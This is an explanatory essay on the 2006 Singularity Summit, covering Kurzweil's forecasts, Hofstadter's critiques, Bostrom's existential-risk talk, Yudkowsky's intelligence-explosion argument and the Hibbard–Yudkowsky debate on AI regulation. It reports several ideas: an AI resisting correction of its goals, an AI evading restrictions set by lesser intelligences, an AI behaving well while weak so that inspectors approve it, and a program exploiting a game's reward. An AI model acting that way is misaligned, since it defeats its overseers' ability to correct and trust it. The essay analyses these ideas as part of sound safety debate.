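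In the same reply he addressed the image of an event horizon, which the Summit's programme used in its definition of the Singularity. He wrote that seeing past a horizon is difficult but not impossible, and that people can work out something about the far side by reasoning, as they do for black holes. This lets him forecast life after the Singularity without contradicting the definition, but it means that "event horizon" now means little more than "hard to predict".

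The organisers had also announced that Kurzweil would explain how humans would stay in control. In his written answer, he said that people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". He was still optimistic, because he did not expect superintelligence to be separate from humanity. He predicted that from about 2030, microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would link neurons to machine intelligence, which would itself be based at least partly on a model of the human brain. He argued that such an intelligence would still count as human.

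J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, identified a gap in this argument in a comment published with Kurzweil's article in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, a feature introduced by Tucker. Hall agreed that copying the brain would be prudent, since such machines would have our morals built in, but he thought it all too likely that there was a shortcut without that safeguard. He argued that corporations already ran decision software whose algorithms no manager understood, and that it was a short step to software that served the bottom line better than the managers did. The merger also offers little to people who choose not to take part.

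For other dangerous technologies, Kurzweil recommended spending heavily on defences and giving up a few specific capabilities, which he called narrow relinquishment. He and Bill Joy had jointly criticised the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, and he supported guidelines against machines that can copy themselves in the wild. He opposed broad bans, saying in July that they would drive the work underground and deprive responsible scientists of the tools they need for defence. These proposals are sensible for weapons and accidents, but they do not address the technology he had said nobody could control.

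### Hofstadter's talk

Hofstadter objected to Kurzweil's forecast of uploading, in which a human mind is copied into a computer and runs there. According to *Short Attention Span Theater*, he used original cartoons to refute the forecast. CNN Money reported that Kurzweil expected uploading shortly after nanotechnology took over manufacturing in the 2020s. In his forecast, people would keep backups of their knowledge, skills and personality, which he called a virtual immortality.

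This was a good place to attack, because the genome's simplicity does not support the case for uploading. An engineer who wants to build a thinking machine needs only the general design of a brain, but uploading a particular person requires recording whatever makes that person's brain different from everyone else's. Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 100 trillion connections, which even at one byte each would hold a million times as much information as the compressed genome. Even a perfect recording would leave open the old question of whether the copy is the same person or somebody exactly like him.

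Hofstadter also complained more broadly about standards of argument. An audience member wrote in Science and Reason that his best point was that much more rigorous discussion was needed. Hofstadter had been trying to contribute to such discussion since Kurzweil's 1999 book, after which he wrote the paper *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity*.

*Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*, a post on an online forum, quotes an interview in which Hofstadter compared reading Kurzweil and Moravec to eating good food blended with dog excrement. He said that their solid and crazy ideas were so thoroughly mixed that it was very hard to separate them, and that both men were too intelligent to dismiss.

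Hofstadter conceded a good deal by asking scientists to examine the scenario carefully. Someone who thought the whole scenario impossible would have no reason to ask, and would hardly call his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". Science and Reason counted him among the less hostile sceptics. Kurzweil had a fair answer to the demand for rigour, since he had published dates, graphs and numerical estimates that critics can check.

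### Whether an exponential has a knee

Hofstadter also made the mathematical objection that an exponential curve has no "knee". In June 2008 msg (2008) posted *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* to the discussion site Hacker News. One commenter linked to a video of the Stanford talk and singled out this objection, and another, who had been in the audience, also remembered it. The first commenter dated the talk to 2007, but Hofstadter did not speak at that year's Summit. The mistake probably arose because the Singularity Institute put the videos online in 2007, as Boing Boing reported that May.

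The knee is the point where the curve seems to stop rising slowly and shoot upwards. Kurzweil had used the word freely. According to a blogger's notes, *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), he told Microsoft's staff that people often fail to see exponential growth until a "knee point". In *The Futurist*, he wrote that growth starts almost unnoticeably but turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve".

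Hofstadter was right about the mathematics. Take a quantity that doubles once in each unit of time, so that its size at time *t* is 2^t. Move along the curve by any amount *a*, and the size is

2^(t+a) = 2^a × 2^t.

This is the original curve multiplied by a constant, so relabeling the vertical axis by the factor 2^a gives exactly the same picture. Plotted from 0 to 10, the curve looks flat until about 7 and then climbs steeply to 1,024. Plotted from 10 to 20 on a taller axis, it looks flat until about 17. The position of the apparent bend depends on where the plot ends. It always comes about three doublings before the right-hand edge, because the curve there is at one-eighth of its final height.

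The commenter who linked to the video thought the objection was trivial, because one can define the knee as the point "where the slope hits 1". But that point depends on the units. If a company sells 2^t computers in year *t*, and its accountant starts recording sales in thousands, the slope reaches 1 about ten years later, even though the business hasn't changed. Another commenter suggested choosing units that are meaningful to you and accepting whatever knee they give. This answer is better, and close to Kurzweil's own.

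Kurzweil had conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" before Hofstadter raised the point. He did so on 3 May, in a reply to Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who had argued in The Technium, his online book in progress, that the takeoff of an exponential always appears to come "just about now". Kurzweil maintained that growth still becomes explosive when it reaches "transformative levels", and gave the Internet as his example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same number of doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed how ordinary people lived.

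So Kurzweil's case needs a threshold from outside the curve, not a knee in it. For the Internet the threshold was roughly the size of the public, and for machine intelligence it is the capacity of the human brain. The audience member who took Hofstadter's point as proof that Kurzweil did not understand basic mathematics was therefore unfair, though Kurzweil could have avoided the criticism by dropping the word "knee". The objection does remove one source of persuasion. A graph that bends sharply upwards just after the present makes readers feel strongly that something is about to happen, but a graph drawn in 1950 would give them the same feeling.

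Kelly's other criticism was stronger. It concerned Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which has logarithmic scales on both axes and shows milestones of evolution and technology falling along a straight line towards the present. Equal steps on such a scale mark a thousand years ago, a hundred, ten and one, so the line heads towards infinitely rapid change at whatever moment someone draws it. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present and got strange results. Kurzweil replied that it was "utterly invalid" to extend a line on that kind of chart, and that the chart showed only that change had sped up in the past. He was right, but this means that the chart cannot be used to predict a singularity, despite its title.

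Real growth may also stop being exponential. An S-shaped curve starts out looking just like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. Unlike an exponential, it has a special point, halfway up, where growth begins to slow. Kurzweil accepted that every exponential ends, and Chao and Aggarwal recorded his usual comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of resources. He answered that computing's limits are "not very limiting", and that one must check case by case whether a new technology is ready to take over from the old. That is reasonable, but it makes continued exponential growth depend on a series of separate engineering successes rather than on a law.

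### How the forecasts turned out

Fight Aging! quoted two dated predictions from reports of the keynote. The first was that by 2020 a $1,000 personal computer would have the power of the human brain, which Kurzweil put at 10^16 calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card released in September 2020, did about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, or about 10^14 of the less precise kind that neural networks use. That was short of Kurzweil's figure by a factor of about 100 to 300, a gap that would take seven or eight years to close at one doubling a year. In 2025 a $999 card, the RTX 5080, still fell short by a factor of five or six, even by Nvidia's most favorable count. By the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, Kurzweil's prediction was roughly on time.

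Kurzweil's second prediction, that within 15 years medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year, was wrong. American life expectancy was a little under 78 years in 2006. By 2021, when the 15 years ended, it had fallen to 76.4 because of Covid-19. It rose by about a year in both 2022 and 2023, the pace he had predicted, but this only made up for the earlier fall. In 2024 it was 79.0, little more than a year higher than in 2006.

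Brain science also ran behind Kurzweil's schedule. He allowed twenty years, until 2026, for working out all the regions of the human brain. In 2024 neuroscientists won acclaim for publishing a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. No one has built the molecular factories he expected around 2025, a few years before human-level machines.

The prediction that sounded wildest in 2006, that a machine would pass the Turing test, has held up best. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of character,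 and 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

Five minutes is a short test, though Alan Turing suggested that length in 1950. Kurzweil agreed to a harder test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass it by 2029. Under their rules, each judge questions each candidate for two hours. Imitating a person well for five minutes does not settle that bet, but few of the people who laughed at the date in 2006 would have expected machines to get this far four years before the deadline.

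Kurzweil was less successful in predicting how it would happen. His case for cheap computing has held up much better than his case for where the software would come from. Designers built language models by training them on enormous quantities of text, not by scanning brains. Hall came closer in his comment on Kurzweil's article in Tucker's feature. He expected artificial intelligence well before detailed brain scans, and thought the breakthroughs needed for programs to learn for themselves could easily come within ten years.

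### Hofstadter changes his mind

Two years after the Summit, Hofstadter still disliked the future Kurzweil predicted as much as he doubted it. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes an interview in which he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, "it certainly would spell the end of human life". A world with real artificial intelligence would be too alien for him, and he preferred one in which computers were "still very very stupid". He also said that Kurzweil was terrified of dying and that this fear badly distorted his vision. That may be true, but it would not by itself make Kurzweil's price extrapolations wrong, and Hofstadter was no more impartial, since he had a preference of his own about how computers should turn out.

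Hofstadter's fear predated language models. He had been badly upset by EMI, a program that composed music in the style of dead composers. When he played one piece by EMI and one by Chopin to an audience at a music school, many of the faculty mistook EMI's piece for the real Chopin. He later told a group at Google that EMI had terrified him because it threatened to destroy what he most cherished about humanity. He was reassured by his belief that machines remained a very long way from general intelligence.

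By 2023 he had lost that belief. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) notes in its introduction that he had been a vigorous critic of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI language models. In an interview posted on 29 June that year, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he explained that he had grown up with rigid computers, on which a single typing error could ruin a program. Making such machines behave fluidly had seemed "infinitely far away". Now he thought computers might soon leave the human race far behind, which he found terrifying and depressing.

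Hofstadter still disliked the machines. In July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic complaining that a piece GPT-4 had written in imitation of his style sounded nothing like him.

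## Superintelligence as a danger: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the call for regulation

Kurzweil wrote that nobody could control a superintelligence, but this did not alarm him much because he expected people to merge with it. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were more worried, because both thought people might build a superintelligence badly and never get the chance to correct the mistake.

### Existential risk

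Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" four years before the Summit. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six categories by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is endurable if its victims can recover or find a way to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently ruins their chances of the life they want. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a thinner ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal.

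The text of Bostrom's Stanford talk survives in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), though the introduction wrongly gives it a title about longevity. In the talk he used a finer version of his risk grid, with a fourth scope, "transgenerational", for harms that also reach everyone who might live later. This scope distinguishes existential risks from ageing, which may kill everybody now alive and is therefore global and terminal, but which a later generation could still cure. An existential risk leaves nobody in a position to recover. Bostrom defined it as one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

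The second half of that definition covers many futures in which people survive. To show this, Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but permanently loses the chance to develop into what he called post-humanity. In a "shriek", people or their successors reach post-humanity but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a flourishing civilisation slowly loses the things it valued. He listed badly programmed superintelligence as a possible bang and flawed superintelligence as a possible shriek. Another shriek was an uploaded human mind that repeatedly improved itself and took over, which he said might preserve one small part of humanity, but "it should have been all of us".

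These categories contain a value judgement that not everyone at the Summit shared. Bill McKibben wanted people to refuse the new technologies. Bostrom would have to class such a refusal as a crunch if it were permanent.

Bostrom gave the audience four opinions on how great the danger was. The philosopher John Leslie had put it at 30 per cent over five centuries and the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 per cent over one. The judge Richard Posner had called it significant without giving a number, and Bostrom himself had written 25 per cent. He admitted that the numbers were to some extent "grabbed from a hat", and that people who believe the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

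He nevertheless called this a consensus that the risk was very high, which overstated how closely the estimates agreed. If the risk is constant, Leslie's figure comes to about 7 per cent a century, a seventh of Rees's. Bostrom (2009) noted that Leslie had relied partly on the controversial Doomsday argument, according to which the number of people born so far makes it unlikely that vastly more will follow. Rees was also answering a different question, whether our present civilisation would last the century, and a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

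Bostrom was more convincing when he said that the main threats come from human activity. Our species has survived 100,000 years of earthquakes, meteors and volcanoes. If natural disasters had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out each century, the odds of surviving that long would be about 1 in 23,000. This reasoning is weakened by a selection effect, because only a species that has survived can do the calculation, however high the risk was. Still, we have no comparable record of surviving nanotechnology or superintelligence.

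Bostrom suspected that so few people worked on the risk of human extinction because of an insensitivity to numbers that psychologists call scope neglect. In one experiment, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. On average people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Bostrom told any philanthropists in the hall that, from a roughly utilitarian point of view, even the tiniest reduction in existential risk was arguably worth more than anything else they could do. About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2006, so cutting the risk by one in a million would have saved 6,500 lives on average, not counting future generations. But a donor has to know that the gift lowers the risk, because a gift that is as likely to do harm as good has no expected value, however many lives are at stake. Bostrom himself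 said that ideas that seem good sometimes raise the risk, and that the main finding so far was that "we don't really know" what to do.

His recommendations were cautious. He wanted more research on how to study such risks, institutions concerned with them, monitoring of diseases and asteroids, work on safe nanotechnology, and Friendly AI research. He did not claim these were the best possible measures, and he did not recommend laws about AI.

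### Which technology should come first

The organisers had announced a question for Bostrom, whether superintelligence could help with other dangers such as nanotechnological war, but the transcript contains no answer to it. He discussed nanotechnological weapons only as a danger, which might arise from deliberate use, an accident, or an arms race that made accidents more likely. Nobody had such weapons in 2006, but he thought they would rank high, alongside superintelligence, among possible future causes of sudden extinction.

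The announced question came from Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk. But people may be able to choose whether superintelligence or nanotechnology comes first. If superintelligence comes first and turns out well, it can help to prevent a nanotechnological war. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it unaided and then face superintelligence as well.

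Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys us when it comes first, and *s* the chance that superintelligence does. The chances of surviving both are then

(1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first, and 1 − *s* if superintelligence does.

If *n* is 20 per cent and *s* is 30 per cent (figures invented for the example), humanity's chance of survival is 56 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second.

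This comparison assumes that *s* is the same in both cases, and it probably isn't. To reach superintelligence first, its builders may have to hurry and leave safety problems unsolved. If hurrying raises *s* from 30 to 44 per cent, the advantage disappears. Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible and with great care, but those aims conflict. Kip Werking had raised the same difficulty with the Singularity Institute a month before the Summit, asking why it should not put its effort into delay.

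A machine that could stop every government and every terrorist from misusing nanotechnology would need something close to authority over all of them, which creates a political difficulty too. Bostrom's argument supports building it only if its makers can be trusted with that authority or can give the machine aims that everyone else could accept.

### Yudkowsky's talk

Yudkowsky's talk was about those aims, or at least why they would matter so much. One viewer of the video summarised the talk in Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007). Yudkowsky began by saying that people usually picture intelligence on a scale from humans with a low IQ to humans with a high one. He put the simplest forms of life at one end instead, so that all humans fall within a narrow band. We underrate intelligence, he said, because we spend our lives among other humans and seldom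 compare ourselves with mice or lizards.

On that scale, a machine might stay below the human range for a long time and then pass through it quickly. Observers expecting a gradual climb from dull to brilliant would get little warning.

Yudkowsky then argued that intelligence is the most powerful force in the universe, because it reshapes its surroundings to suit its needs. In a five-minute introduction to the subject, separate from the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky (2007) made the same point by calling intelligence the source of technology. If people then use technology to improve intelligence, they create a feedback loop. I. J. Good had described this loop forty years earlier, and Yudkowsky credited him at the Summit. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI with access to its own source code that could write a better version of itself, which would then write the next.

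Yudkowsky gave a fuller argument for expecting an intelligence explosion in a book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", which is a different text from his Summit talk. He wrote it for a volume that Bostrom was editing and circulated the draft on 4 June, three weeks after the Summit (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*). In the chapter he pointed out that people already improve themselves to a limited extent by learning and practising, and that new discoveries help them to make more. But they have never been able to change the brain that makes those discoveries, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI, he argued, could change the equivalent part of itself.

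He compared the result to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died out. The mathematics carries over directly. Suppose that each unit of improvement allows an AI to find another *k* units. The total gain is

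1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + ...

If *k* is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*), so an AI with a *k* of one half gains twice its first improvement in total. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A tiny difference in *k* therefore separates a modest improvement from an explosion, which is why Yudkowsky thought slow progress in AI research did not mean that a finished AI would develop slowly.

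Fermi had measured *k* while his pile was still too small to sustain a reaction, and he knew roughly when it would pass 1. Nobody had measured anything similar for a self-improving program, or could say whether *k* would stay above 1 once the easy improvements had run out. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) called Yudkowsky's companion chapter on human biases excellent. But he thought Yudkowsky had not worked enough on the step Hanson found hardest to accept, in which a single isolated AI suddenly goes from negligible to overwhelming power. That was a fair complaint, since much of Yudkowsky's case for urgency depends on that step.

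Yudkowsky ended by saying that an intelligence explosion could reshape the universe more than everything people had done so far, and that it was "the responsibility of this generation" to shape it. Before the event, he told a newspaper that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very, very bad otherwise, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

His claim that people can shape the explosion beforehand required some reason to think that their choices would last through it. His research was on this problem, the stability of goals in an AI that modifies itself. Such an AI judges each proposed change by its current goals, so it has little reason to adopt a change that would work against them. Its goals would therefore tend to survive the explosion whether they were good or bad, and an AI with bad goals would resist anyone who tried to correct them.

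### What Friendly AI was

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a self-improving AI with good goals, and tried to define it precisely in a long 2001 document, *Creating Friendly AI*. Under this definition, as Hibbard (2003) described it in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the AI would study most of humanity closely enough to separate each mind into what all people share, what varies between them along a bell curve, and what belongs to one personality. It would then work out a form of altruism from the first two.

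Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that only an AI that was already superintelligent could do this. Until then, somebody would have to give it values to learn by, and the document left those to the programmers. The objection was sound. By June 2006 Yudkowsky had abandoned the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and said he would be offended if anyone presented them as his current approach. Friendly AI was therefore an unsolved problem when he spoke at Stanford.

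Hibbard thought he had a simpler approach. In a 2001 journal article, he had proposed training a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into a much more powerful machine as its basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded it and human unhappiness punished it.

In his draft chapter, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of what not to do. He asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He paired this example with a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a US Army neural network that researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because all the tank pictures had been taken in cloudy weather.

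Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, protested the next day that he had never proposed using the kind of network the Army had used. He also thought the smiling-faces example absurd, because a superintelligence would recognise happiness better than any person and would "certainly not be fooled" by a molecular drawing. In his newer design, the machine would keep learning what counts as a happy human, and the people it currently recognised as human would correct it.

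Yudkowsky replied that the failure did not depend on the machine being fooled. The machine would consist of its instructions, so it would not review them, notice that they missed the programmers' point and hand them back. While it was still weak, it could not make molecular faces, so its trainers would have no occasion to teach it that these do not count. By the time it could make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh its trainers' frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the newer design, which does have an obvious flaw. If the machine decides who is human, and those humans correct its judgement, an early mistake about who counts can confirm itself.

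Later evidence partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hibbard. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players by about 20 per cent without finishing the race. This was a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's problem. But Hibbard expected advanced machines to understand what people mean by happiness, and today's language models largely do. They could explain why a molecular smile does not make anyone happy. The remaining dispute is whether a machine that understands what people want will also pursue it.

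### The speaker who was not invited

In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, sent to several mailing lists three days before the Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained that no speaker was going to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted somebody at the meeting to defend regulation, though he was not trying to convince his readers that it was a good idea. He had read the speakers' statements on the Summit's website and discussed the speakers who seemed most likely to do so. Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but was pessimistic about regulating AI. McKibben wanted a total ban, which Hibbard considered both shameful and politically impossible. Yudkowsky was clear about the danger and "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation".

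That left Bostrom, who Hibbard hoped might take up the subject, but in the transcript he did not. He came closest when he listed misguided world government among the possible crunches, adding that this did not mean one should be for or against international government. Judging by the two talks most concerned with danger, Hibbard's complaint was justified.

He wrote that the obvious person to invite was James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He also suggested the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader with an interest in new technology.

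Hughes (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, agreed the same day that discussions of superintelligence had neglected regulation. Hibbard wanted a popular movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to protect the public from whoever owned the machines, whereas Hughes wanted to protect technological progress from the public's likely reaction. He expected calls for complete prohibition and thought that moderate rules against hostile uses and runaway AI would help to head them off. He also put forward Gary Marchant, a law professor who had written about how well global regulation of genetics and nanotechnology worked. The organisers included Hughes the following year, and *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007) is a transcript of his talk.

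Someone on one of the lists advised Hibbard to submit questions, and that afternoon he sent two messages to the Summit's address at Stanford. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how Yudkowsky would get other people to use his design, except through government.

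Kurzweil claimed that a greater intelligence will always find a way around restrictions devised by a lesser one. In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether designers could avoid this by building an AI that valued human happiness and so had no motive to evade its restrictions. Hibbard also questioned Kurzweil's assurance that AI would share our values because it would be part of us, pointing out that some people's values have caused others great misery. If a few people became radically more intelligent and kept all their competitive instincts, Hibbard argued, the majority might not want to live in the resulting society.

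It is not known whether anyone asked the speakers these questions. Hibbard recorded only that he had sent them. MIRI lists recordings of two panel discussions with questions from that day, but no transcript of either.

Yudkowsky faced the sharpest of the three questions, a choice between seizing power and relying on the state. But the Institute had already published a third answer, which Hibbard had quoted in 2003. The Institute argued that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem of Friendly AI well.

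Hibbard found this naive. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, he argued, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Whoever paid for the computers would choose the AIs' values, which meant profit for a corporation and political or military power for a government. He was right about the cost, at least, as the leading AI companies now train their models in data centres that cost billions.

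### One specific regulation

Yudkowsky had a standard reply to people who called for regulation. He challenged them to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. In May 2003 he told Hibbard that no one who favoured regulating AI had yet managed to do so.

Yudkowsky's demand for detail was reasonable, because a vague call for regulation can hide the fact that nobody knows what the regulators should require. He also considered the side effects of a failed attempt. A law that stopped careful researchers and missed careless ones would make things worse. But he was asking for more detail than he could have given about Friendly AI.

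Three days later Hibbard (2003) drafted a rule in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. It would require any machine that learned and could perform at least 10^15 operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would define happiness by training a program to recognise it through supervised learning. Weather models and other harmless programs would fall outside the rule because they did not learn, or could get an exemption after an inspection.

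He described two ways to enforce it. Under the stricter one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. That project would have several competing designs and enough money to lure talented people away from illegal work. The milder version would also license private projects. Inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that their machines complied.

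He proposed to catch cheats by monitoring both hardware and people. Only a few companies could make chips, though many could buy them, so manufacturers could build in a device that shut down any powerful chip working in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project would involve many people, some of whom would quarrel or take bribes. Treaties would extend the rule to other countries, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would carry out inspections.

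Hibbard had met the demand for something specific, while admitting that he had no experience of politics, law or regulation. Some of his numbers are now out of date. One of his stricter rules would have barred ordinary shops from selling chips above a limit of, at most, about 10^12 operations a second. He thought that speed should be plenty for graphics and sound, the main things for which people need computing power close at hand. Nvidia's $699 graphics card of 2020 was some thirty times faster, and by the company's most favourable count a single $999 card of 2025 exceeds his limit for an entire machine. Under his rules, people who play video games would now need exemptions from inspectors. A regulator could raise the limit, but Hibbard had also foreseen the opposite failure, in which somebody achieves human-level intelligence with far less computing power than the rule covers.

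The clause about happiness was a more serious weakness. Yudkowsky answered the same day, in a passage that Hibbard quoted, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. The machine would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. An inspector would see a well-behaved machine and approve it. If Yudkowsky was right, the law would have been worse than no law, because it would have required every large project in the country to make the same fatal mistake.

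His objection applies only to the clause about happiness. The rest of Hibbard's plan consists of a limit on computing power, a licence, an inspector and a treaty. These measures would not make an AI safe, but together they could delay the most dangerous projects until somebody learned how to do that. Whether they would meet Yudkowsky's challenge depends on how useful the extra time would be and whether the police could find projects that continued in secret.

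Yudkowsky doubted that legislators could handle even this. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he wrote that democracy has no divine right and confers only "the illusion of infallibility". He considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard said this reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people. He thought people who wanted a safe Singularity for the public should respect the public enough to ask for its consent. Yudkowsky's point about ignorance was fair, but it also applied to small private institutes, and voters can at least remove members of Congress.

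The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Hibbard quoted, thought the two sides' underlying disagreement was about speed. Some people expected a hard takeoff, in which one group has a radical insight about design and its program rapidly improves itself. The danger might then arise in a small office unknown to inspectors, and the outcome would depend on whether the people there understood what they were doing. In a soft takeoff, the dangerous machines would be large and expensive and take several years to build, so governments would have time to find them and act. Hibbard expected AI to appear first in huge facilities, which a government could detect by the resources they used.

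Yudkowsky's side has since come to support government action. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called for an international ban on developing superintelligence. MIRI's researchers also drafted an agreement that would limit the computing power used in training and monitor large collections of chips, much as Hibbard had suggested. Current laws are far milder. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

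## Evidence from engineering: Thrun, Drexler and Smart

The argument about regulation depended largely on how quickly machines would improve. Sebastian Thrun, K. Eric Drexler and John Smart approached that question through engineering rather than philosophy. Thrun had a working machine, Drexler had designs for unbuilt machines, and Smart had a theory about why technology speeds up.

### Stanley's drive across the desert

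Thrun spoke about Stanley, a Volkswagen that his team at Stanford had turned into a self-driving car. On 8 October 2005, Stanley won the Grand Challenge, a desert race that DARPA, the American military's research agency, held for vehicles with no driver or remote control. Science and Reason reported that Thrun said little about the Singularity and used Stanley to represent the state of the art in artificial intelligence.

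In the first race, in March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course and the best of them covered about 7 miles, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006). Nineteen months later, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile course and five completed it, four of them within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, stopped at sunset about 80 miles along the route, idled overnight and finished the next day. Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 miles an hour and beating the next car by about 11 minutes.

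*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the car worked. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 points marking the course, with a speed limit and a width for every stretch. The file gave Stanley its route, but the car still had to find drivable ground inside the corridor, avoid obstacles and choose a safe speed.

Five lasers on the roof pointed forward at slightly different angles and measured the shape of the ground up to 25 metres ahead. A colour camera had a longer range but could not measure height, so as the car drove, the software used the lasers to identify safe ground nearby, learned what it looked like, and searched the camera's picture for more of it. Satellite positioning and motion sensors tracked the car itself. About 30 programs ran at once on three computers in the boot and could adjust the steering 20 times a second.

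The basic steering rule was short. If *ψ* is the angle between the car and its planned path, *x* the distance of the front wheels from that path and *u* the speed, the computer turned the wheels to the angle

*δ* = *ψ* + arctan(*kx*/*u*).

The first term points the wheels parallel to the path and the second turns them back towards it, more gently at high speed. The constant *k* sets how strongly the car corrects its distance from the path. A small error shrinks in proportion to e^(−*kt*), so if *k* is 1 per second, a car one metre off its path is 37 centimetres off after one second and 5 after three. The team added corrections for delays in the steering and for slipping tyres.

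Stanley needed its sensors as well as its map. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, the corridor in the file did not line up with the road, and Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. Thrun and colleagues thought that a car following the file's points without sensing the road would probably have failed there. The camera may have decided the race, because without it Stanley could not have safely exceeded 25 miles an hour and would have finished about 11 minutes later, possibly behind one of Carnegie Mellon University's cars.

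The paper reported Stanley's faults. The laser data stalled 17 times, which put phantom obstacles on the car's map. Four of these incidents made the car swerve noticeably, once on an open lake bed. The software could not tell tall grass from rocks or drive in traffic. Stanley met only one other robot all day, and DARPA stopped it so that Stanley could pass.

The race showed that a machine could do a skilled but narrow job for seven hours without help. Thrun does not seem to have claimed more, since his title referred only to progress toward human-level intelligence "in autonomous cars". DARPA made the bolder prediction that the success of Stanley's learning methods would affect other areas of machine learning and cognition. One race was thin evidence for that, but the prediction has held up well. Today's language models also learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer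 wrote.

### Why one jump is not an exponential

CNN Money's columnist thought it would be hard to find a better example of the exponential improvement Kurzweil described. The best distance had risen from 7 miles to 132, nearly nineteenfold. If the growth was exponential, the distance had doubled every four and a half months.

But two points fit many curves. If the growth was exponential, the best car should have managed about 2,500 miles after another 19 months, and if it was linear, about 257. Nobody could tell from the race which was right, because the course ended at 132 miles. For the second race, DARPA had also doubled the prize to $2 million and changed the course, and 195 teams applied instead of 106. Even in 2005, the median vehicle stopped after 26 miles.

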